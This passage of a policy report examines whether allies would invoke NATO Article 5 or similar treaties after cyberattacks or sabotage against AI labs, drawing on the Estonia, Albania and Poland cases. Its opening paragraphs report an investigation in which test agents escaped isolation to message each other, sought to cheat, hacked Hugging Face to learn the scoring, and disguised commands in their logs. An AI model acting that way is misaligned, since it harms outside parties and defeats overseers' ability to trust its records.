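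According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had been testing AI agents' ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a government asked for any of it.

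This was an intrusion, not a destructive attack, so nobody would have called it an armed attack even if a state had been responsible. Both companies are also based in the United States. But the incident makes an attacker's skill weaker evidence that a state was involved. The BGH relied partly on the Nord Stream bombers' skill and training to conclude that a state was probably behind them. That makes sense for a team planting explosives 70 metres under the sea, but less sense for a cyberattack, now that a private company's AI agents can run a large and skilful one by accident. Investigators can't rely much on motive either, because an agent that steals files to pass a test looks like a spy from the outside.

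The investigators had far better evidence than the victim of a hostile state could expect. OpenAI admitted responsibility and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But the agents had researched ways to alter or delete their own records, and in about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated, they disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. The datasets also missed some of the activity, and the activity they did capture was so extensive that METR had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

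If a foreign company's agents damaged an allied lab in the same way, its government would not be responsible merely because the company was based there. The victim could ask that government to stop an ongoing attack and could sue the company, but it would have no grounds for self-defence against the state. A government might exploit this by ordering sabotage and blaming it on a company's runaway agents. If its army ran those agents, the excuse would probably fail, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. If a private lab ran them, the victim would have to prove that the government had given the instructions or controlled the operation.

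## How allies have responded to cyberattacks and sabotage so far

As far as the public record shows, no NATO member has formally asked its allies to invoke Article 5 over a cyberattack or covert sabotage. Albania considered doing so in 2022 but decided against it. Targeted governments have instead expelled diplomats, imposed sanctions and accepted technical help, and their allies have mostly backed them with statements and sanctions of their own.

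### From a request to a response

If the lab's government wanted its allies to invoke Article 5, its ambassador to NATO would normally ask for a meeting of the North Atlantic Council. Every member keeps an ambassador in Brussels, so the Council can meet within hours. The government would present its evidence, probably in secret, and allies could add their own intelligence. The Council decides without a vote. The secretary general can circulate a draft decision, which is adopted if no member objects before a deadline. Under this "silence procedure", a single objection sends the draft back for more talks. A doubtful ally may not need to object, because it can ask for more evidence or suggest milder wording, such as "hostile activity" instead of "armed attack".

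If the Council agreed, each government would then decide what to contribute. A joint NATO operation would need a further decision by the Council.

A failed request for help under a mutual defense treaty could leave the victim worse off than no request, since it would show the attacker that the allies disagree. A sensible government would therefore sound out Washington, London and Berlin first, and would probably drop the idea if they were unenthusiastic. This makes the lack of formal requests hard to interpret. Some governments may have believed they had not suffered an armed attack, while others may have expected their allies to refuse.

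The US–Japan alliance has only two members and no council. Officials would talk through the Alliance Coordination Mechanism, a set of joint bodies the two countries created in 2015. Japan's cabinet would decide whether the country had suffered an armed attack, and its parliament would have to approve the use of the armed forces, though in an emergency it could do so afterwards. The American president would decide separately. If the United States disagreed, Japan would have no other treaty ally to ask for help, whereas a NATO member could still ask Britain, France or Poland.

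Even practical help requires both governments to agree. In 2020, American intelligence discovered that Chinese military hackers had broken into Japan's classified defence networks, The Washington Post reported in 2023. The head of US Cyber Command flew to Tokyo, and the Americans offered a team to help remove the hackers. Japanese officials did not want another country's military inside their networks, so Japan hired private firms and the Americans advised. An AI lab with secrets to protect might also object to having a foreign military in its networks.

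### Estonia and Albania

The cyberattacks on Estonia began in late April 2007, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn. Estonian politicians blamed Russia, which denied involvement and refused to help investigators. Jaak Aaviksoo, the defence minister, acknowledged that NATO did not regard cyberattacks as clear military action, so Estonia could not count on Article 5. Specialists from allied countries helped filter out the junk traffic, and an Estonian court eventually fined one student. *NATO Self-Defense*, by Kumar, Brown and colleagues, traces NATO's debate about cyberattacks and collective defence to the attacks on Estonia. The alliance adopted its first cyber defence policy in 2008.

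Albania had a stronger case after hackers attacked its government's networks on 15 July 2022 with ransomware and a program that erased data. The government shut down its websites and its online portal, which handled most public services. The FBI later found that the hackers had first broken in about 14 months before the attack. Iran's apparent motive was that Albania shelters members of the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Microsoft, which helped investigate, estimated that the destructive part of the attack affected less than a tenth of the network.

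On 7 September Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, blamed Iran for the cyberattack, cut diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. The North Atlantic Council expressed solidarity the next day, and on 9 September the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. American military specialists also searched Albanian networks for remaining intruders. Rama said in October that he had considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5 but had chosen not to.

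Albania's case for treating the cyberattack as an armed attack was weaker on harm than on attribution. The United States and Britain publicly agreed that Iran was responsible. Disabling a government's services comes close to what Norway describes as an armed attack, but Albania recovered and nobody died.

The allies' response did not stop the attacks. Within days of Albania cutting diplomatic relations with Iran, hackers struck Albania's border-control system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

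### Arson and a bombed railway

Physical sabotage has become common in Europe. Cook and Moulson (2026), in *NATO chief calls for calm*, report that the Associated Press's map of Russian hybrid attacks grew from 59 incidents in March 2025 to more than 200 in September 2026, a total that appears to be cumulative. In May 2024 the North Atlantic Council expressed deep concern about sabotage, violence and electronic interference, and according to Euromaidan Press (2024) the Council referred to cases affecting seven members, from Estonia to the United Kingdom.

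Some of the targets were private businesses. In March 2024 men working for Russia's Wagner group burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Britain prosecuted the men, and their leader received a 17-year prison sentence. In May 2024 a fire destroyed about 1,400 shops and other small businesses in a Warsaw shopping centre. A year later Poland blamed Russia and closed the Russian consulate in Kraków. Neither government suggested that its allies owed it help under Article 5.

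Poland reacted faster and more angrily in November 2025, after an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, a supply route to Ukraine. The damage was considerable but nobody was hurt, according to Inayatullah (2025), *Polish railway explosion 'act of sabotage,' says PM Tusk*. Within days, Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Poland to close last operating Russian consulate after rail sabotage incident* (2025) reports. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski closed Russia's last consulate in Poland, in Gdańsk. He told parliament the explosion was state terrorism, and the government sent 10,000 soldiers to guard critical infrastructure, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland deploys 10,000 troops, closes Russian consulate after rail blast* (2025).

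Sikorski then briefed his NATO colleagues in Brussels. They agreed that the alliance needed more measures to strengthen deterrence and defence, according to the Polish government's *Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski takes part in NATO foreign ministers meeting* (2025). Poland could have argued that the sabotage was an armed attack. Under the rule in Graham's manual, force "liable to cause" casualties can qualify as one, and a bomb on a passenger line fits that description. But Poland used its strongest language only in parliament and did not invoke the treaty.

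Franke, an analyst interviewed in Michigan Public's *Russia's hybrid warfare rattles Poland and NATO* (2026), thinks that deaths clearly linked to Russia might take the allies into "Article 5 territory", though invoking the article would not automatically lead to a military response. The prediction is plausible if a derailed train killed dozens of people, but less so if fewer died. After the explosions at Vrbětice killed two people, Czechia and its allies responded mainly by expelling diplomats.

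### The attack on Poland's energy system

Six weeks after the railway explosion, Poland suffered the attack that most resembles wiping an AI lab's model weights. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

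At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the built-in software of industrial controllers and deleted system files. The grid operator lost remote control of the sites, but the sites kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, the attackers spent a long time inside the network, where they stole operational information and took control of privileged accounts. They then tried to permanently destroy the plant's data, but security software blocked the malicious program. Security software could also stop attackers who had spent months preparing to delete an AI lab's weights and backups, and the lab's allies would then have to judge an attack that had caused almost no damage.

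The hackers also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They got in through a private section of a mobile phone network that connected the plant's equipment, and shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. The operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

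Polish ministers described the danger differently. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, said the country had been "very close to a blackout", as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). Tusk said the transmission networks were never in danger, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). Gawkowski was warning the public and Tusk was reassuring it, but a victim that wanted to invoke Article 5 would need its ministers to agree on how serious the attack was.

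Experts also disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and methods overlapped heavily with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) links that group to a unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and notes that the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence. ESET blamed Sandworm, which belongs to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU coordinate first simultaneous cyber sanctions*. ESET also said that one group might have broken in and another done the damage. The dispute hardly matters legally, because the FSB and the GRU are both organs of the Russian state. It would matter much more if experts disagreed about whether the attacker was a Russian agency or a criminal gang.

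On 15 January 2026, Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups linked to Russia's secret services for a cyberattack on Poland in late December. The measures he announced that day were domestic, chiefly a new cybersecurity law. Britain and the EU formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16 on 13 July, six and a half months after the attack. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack failed but could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people.

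None of these official statements calls the incident an armed attack. It ruined physical equipment, the controllers, but the damage was small and the intended blackout did not happen. A lab's directors might also notice that the British and EU statements mention only the attacks on energy and heating, even though the attackers used the same kind of destructive program against the manufacturing company on the same day.

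### The condemnations of 2025 and 2026

NATO's statement on Russian cyber activity also came out on 13 July 2026. Its full text, in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, has six paragraphs:

1. The allies condemn Russia's persistent malicious cyber activities and call them a threat to allied security.
2. They express solidarity with the affected members and take note of the British and EU accusations and sanctions.
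3. They call on Russia to stop, and say that it is disregarding agreed norms of responsible behaviour.
4. They say that they have strengthened NATO's framework for using "cyber effects" in its operations.
5. They promise to improve their defences and to keep supporting Ukraine.
6. They declare themselves ready to use all their capabilities against cyber threats, at a time and in a manner they choose, in accordance with international law.

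The fourth paragraph is the most concrete, since "cyber effects" usually means members' own hacking operations, which they can offer to NATO's commanders. The statement does not mention Article 5, armed attacks or Poland. It accuses Russia of ignoring norms, which are voluntary, and does not say which legal rule Russia broke. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) goes a little further by saying that the activities violated international law, but it mentions only sanctions and diplomacy as remedies.

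NATO's 2025 condemnation named the GRU and listed the four allies that had recently accused it, including Estonia and France. In its 2026 statement, the Council left it to Britain and the EU to name the FSB. Both statements end with almost the same promise to respond when and how the allies choose, despite the year of further attacks between them.

NATO responded similarly in May 2025, when Czechia blamed a group tied to China's Ministry of State Security for hacking its foreign ministry. In the *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies "recognise" that the Czech government made this accusation. This wording lets members support a victim without vouching for its evidence, which would be useful if an AI lab's government accused Beijing and some allies were unconvinced.

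Individual governments provided most of the practical response in July 2026. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, ten of them over a Russian propaganda outlet, and the EU listed nine people and four organisations. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes this as the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions and the first it had adopted in parallel with Britain. Germany, France and Finland summoned Russia's ambassadors. Teknisk Ukeblad's article on the summonses, *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*, mentions no expulsions.

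The sanctions were only loosely aimed at the attack on Poland. Both announcements blame Centre 16 for the attack, but neither identifies anyone on its list as an officer of that unit. The British list includes senior GRU officers and the people behind a program that steals passwords. Britain had sanctioned three GRU units and 18 officers a year earlier, on the day of NATO's 2025 condemnation, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Travel bans and frozen bank accounts may inconvenience such people but probably would not deter a government that expected to gain a year's lead in AI.

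On 23 November 2026 NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that allies still too often failed to hold Russia responsible for sabotage and other hybrid attacks, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rutte* (2026). Nine days later he said that Russia knew how far it could go, despite NATO's deliberate vagueness, according to Primorske novices' *Rutte* (2026). If Russia does know the limit, it has evidently concluded that much sabotage falls below it.

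### Help that needs no invocation

Allies can do a great deal without agreeing that there has been an armed attack. The table sets out the main options.

| Response | What it requires | Example | Use after an attack on a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation under Article 4 | A member believes that its security is under threat | Poland, after drones entered its airspace in September 2025 | Sharing evidence while the cause is still in doubt |
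| Technical help | The victim's consent | American teams in Albania, 2022 | Removing intruders and recovering files |
| Expulsions and closed consulates | Nothing beyond a political decision | Poland, after the railway explosion | Disrupting a spy network that recruits staff |
| Sanctions | Authority under national or EU law | Britain and the EU, July 2026 | Punishing the people and firms involved |
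| Prosecution | A suspect within reach of a court | The London warehouse fire | Trying a bomber or a bribed employee |
| Countermeasures | A state's breach of international law | Few acknowledged cases in cyberspace | Disabling the servers that the attackers are using |

Consultation can quickly lead to military action. Poland formally requested Article 4 talks on 10 September 2025, the day it shot down Russian drones with allied help. In the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025), Prime Minister Donald Tusk says there was no reason to claim that Poland was at war. Two days later, according to the Polish government's *Eastern Sentry* (2025), NATO announced an operation to send more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank. A lab's government could ask for similar reinforcement if it feared a drone attack, but aircraft and air defences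 would not help it find an engineer who had been bribed to sabotage the lab.

Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a Lithuanian diplomat writing for CEPA, wants the allies to prepare similar packages for use under Article 5. After a severe cyberattack, he suggests, members' cyber forces might disable or destroy the attackers' servers. After sabotage of cables or pipelines, NATO might inspect suspicious ships or, in an extreme case, impose a naval blockade. He regards Article 5 as a last resort that would need every member's agreement. Many of his proposals, such as sending troops to guard infrastructure, would need only the host country's permission. But a blockade is a use of force and would normally be legal only in self-defence. Destroying a server in another country might also be a use of force, and even disabling one could violate that country's sovereignty.

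### Whether an uninjured ally may take countermeasures

Governments disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. The Nicaragua judgment ruled this out, at least in response to a use of force short of an armed attack, but the International Law Commission's 2001 articles left the wider question open.

In May 2019, Estonian President Kersti Kaljulaid argued that states could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation even if they had not been attacked themselves. France rejected the idea later that year. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to the idea in limited circumstances, while Canada concluded in 2022 that too few states had acted on such a right or accepted it to establish it under international law.

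Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that a country of 1.3 million people may have a right to hack back but nobody able to do it safely, so the right is of little use unless a stronger ally can help. They can also point out that states Russia had not invaded froze its central bank reserves in 2022, though those governments rarely called this a countermeasure. Opponents worry that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers of the law, and that several countries would act on the same mistaken attribution. It would also be hard to keep countermeasures proportionate if five allies all took them.

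Suppose hackers are still deleting files from a lab in Tallinn, and only the United States can shut down the servers they are using in the rival state. Estonia's view would allow the United States to do so at Estonia's request. France's view would make the operation illegal if it violated the rival's sovereignty, unless the hackers had also injured the United States, for example by wiping a copy of the lab's model weights in Iowa. The United States might instead give Estonia the tools and let Estonian officials carry out the operation, but the Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether even that would be lawful.

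This disagreement matters most for attacks like the corrupted training run, where allies probably have no right to use force. Even on the stricter view, they can expel diplomats, ban visitors and refuse to trade unless a treaty forbids it, because a state needs no special justification for acts that are merely unfriendly.

### What experiments and war games suggest

Experiments on public opinion suggest that voters would care more about whether an attack kills people than whether it is a cyberattack. In a 2022 study, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people news reports of fictional cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. Anger explained this support better than fear did. If the same holds for sabotage by a state, voters might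 want a forceful response to the covert explosion but not to the wiping of the weights.

Cyberattacks may provoke less retaliation than equally harmful conventional attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. Schneider also studied war games about international crises that the US Naval War College ran with officials and other experts between 2011 and 2016. The players were generally reluctant to answer cyberattacks with military force.

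Those studies mainly tested reactions to attacks on the participants' own side. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested support for defending allies in experiments about hypothetical invasions, published in 2021. Americans were much more willing to send troops if the victim was a treaty ally. The alliance made the most difference when intervention was costly and the United States had little at stake, partly because people thought that abandoning an ally would be wrong and would damage the country's reputation. This could reassure an allied government whose AI lab is attacked, since few American voters would see much at stake in a company in Paris.

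However, these results do not show how a treaty and a cyberattack together affect support for force. A treaty seems to raise support and a cyberattack seems to lower it, but these effects come from separate experiments and can't simply be added. Researchers also usually tell survey participants who was responsible, while real voters might hear months of denials. Participants don't face the consequences of their choices, and ministers need not follow public opinion. The war games are better evidence of how officials would respond, but the players were mostly American, and the games ended years before sabotage of frontier AI labs became a concern.

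### Would allies ever invoke a treaty over a lab?

A sceptic can build a strong argument from the record:

1. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people in public view.
2. Since 2007 its members have suffered many cyberattacks and acts of sabotage, and no victim has formally asked the others to invoke it again.
3. A covert attack on a lab would resemble those cases, with few or no deaths and a culprit that denied everything.
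4. Allies can respond with sanctions, expulsions and technical help without taking on the risks of an invocation.
5. Any member can block a joint decision.

The sceptic concludes that allies would never invoke the treaty over a lab.

The second premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. No ally has made a request that the others could refuse, and governments that feared Article 5 may have avoided larger attacks. The most expensive cyberattack of the period, NotPetya, was aimed mainly at Ukraine, which is not a NATO member. The third premise fits the theft and the corrupted training run well, but it fits the covert explosion badly, because the explosion kills twelve people and none of the cases above killed that many. On the fourth premise, allies can invoke Article 5 and also take milder measures. In 2001 they used the invocation to organise such measures. The fifth premise rules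 out a joint declaration if one member objects, but the others could still help. The premises therefore justify expecting no invocation after a covert attack that kills nobody, but they don't justify concluding that the allies would never invoke Article 5.

The opposing argument starts from the allies' own statements that cyberattacks and hybrid attacks can qualify as armed attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the 2021 wording on cumulative attacks arguably gives "armed attack" a broader meaning under Article 5 than in international law. If so, the allies might invoke the treaty for its political effect and respond without using force.

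The argument's next premise is that future attacks may be worse. Cook and Moulson report that in September 2026 Denmark's military intelligence service warned that Russia's campaign could come to include sabotage with a high risk of casualties and cyberattacks that cripple critical functions of society. The warning was not about AI labs, but a lab that ran hospital or emergency services could be a target for either kind of attack. If attacks did become this severe, allies' past responses would be a poor guide to how they would respond.

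The argument also depends on Article 5 invocation demanding little enough for reluctant governments to accept. Each ally can legally choose its own contribution, but the political demands could be heavy. Once the allies had declared an armed attack, their voters and the attacker would expect more than travel bans. If nothing more followed, Article 5 would look less credible, and Estonia or Poland might suffer for it later. A government could therefore oppose an invocation to protect the treaty.

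Supporters reply that doing nothing is also risky. If a rival killed twelve people at a data centre and the allies only condemned it, other states would learn that they could safely kill a few people. Both sides worry about the alliance's credibility but disagree about whether a weak invocation would damage it more than none. Their answer probably depends on what the allies could agree to do next. An invocation would look serious if the allies had a substantial package ready, such as air defences, joint cyber operations and severe sanctions. Without one, most governments would prefer a strongly worded statement.

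Some allies might also have mixed motives, because their own AI companies could gain the lab's customers or because their governments shared the attacker's fear of what the lab was building.
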